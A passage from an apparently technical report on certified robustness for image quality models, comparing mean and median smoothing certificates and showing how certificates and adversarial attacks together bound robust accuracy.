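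The choice between mean and median can matter more than these refinements. In the example, with an l2 budget of 0.36, the variance-only certificate allows the mean rating to shift by 0.37. The certificate for the median allows only 0.10 if the noisy ratings follow a normal distribution, because two standard deviations of noise then correspond to two standard deviations of ratings. The mean's limit is higher because a few extreme outputs can move the mean a long way. Gradient information can remove this difference, since the mean's limit is also 0.10 when a constant slope explains all the variation. These figures were calculated for this report from the published formulas.

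Shumitskaya and colleagues found that quality models rate noisy photographs poorly, so they trained a denoiser to clean each noisy copy before the model rates it. The certificate then covers the whole combination of noise, denoiser, quality model and median. Attacks have to target the same combination, or the certificate and the attack results will apply to different models.

Certificates usually limit how far an attack can move a prediction from its clean value, whereas a tolerance may apply to the error relative to the true value. If the clean error is e and the certified limit is c, the error under attack cannot exceed |e| + c. With a clean error of 0.04 and a tolerance of 0.10, the photograph is certified to stay within tolerance only if c is at most 0.06.

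A tester can use this rule to sort the photographs into three groups. Suppose that out of 1,000 photographs, attacks break 300 and certificates cover 450. The true robust accuracy is then between 45% and 70%, apart from the small chance that a sampled certificate is wrong. The other 250 photographs are unresolved, so longer searches and new adaptive attacks should focus on them. The range may stay wide, as it did for the similarity metric LipSim. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of RobustBench because certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models that were not trained for certification.

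Certificates can also be used to find mistakes in the attacks. If an attack moves the ratings of more than a few photographs further than the certificate allows, either the certificate is wrong or the attack has exceeded the budget, as the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" did.
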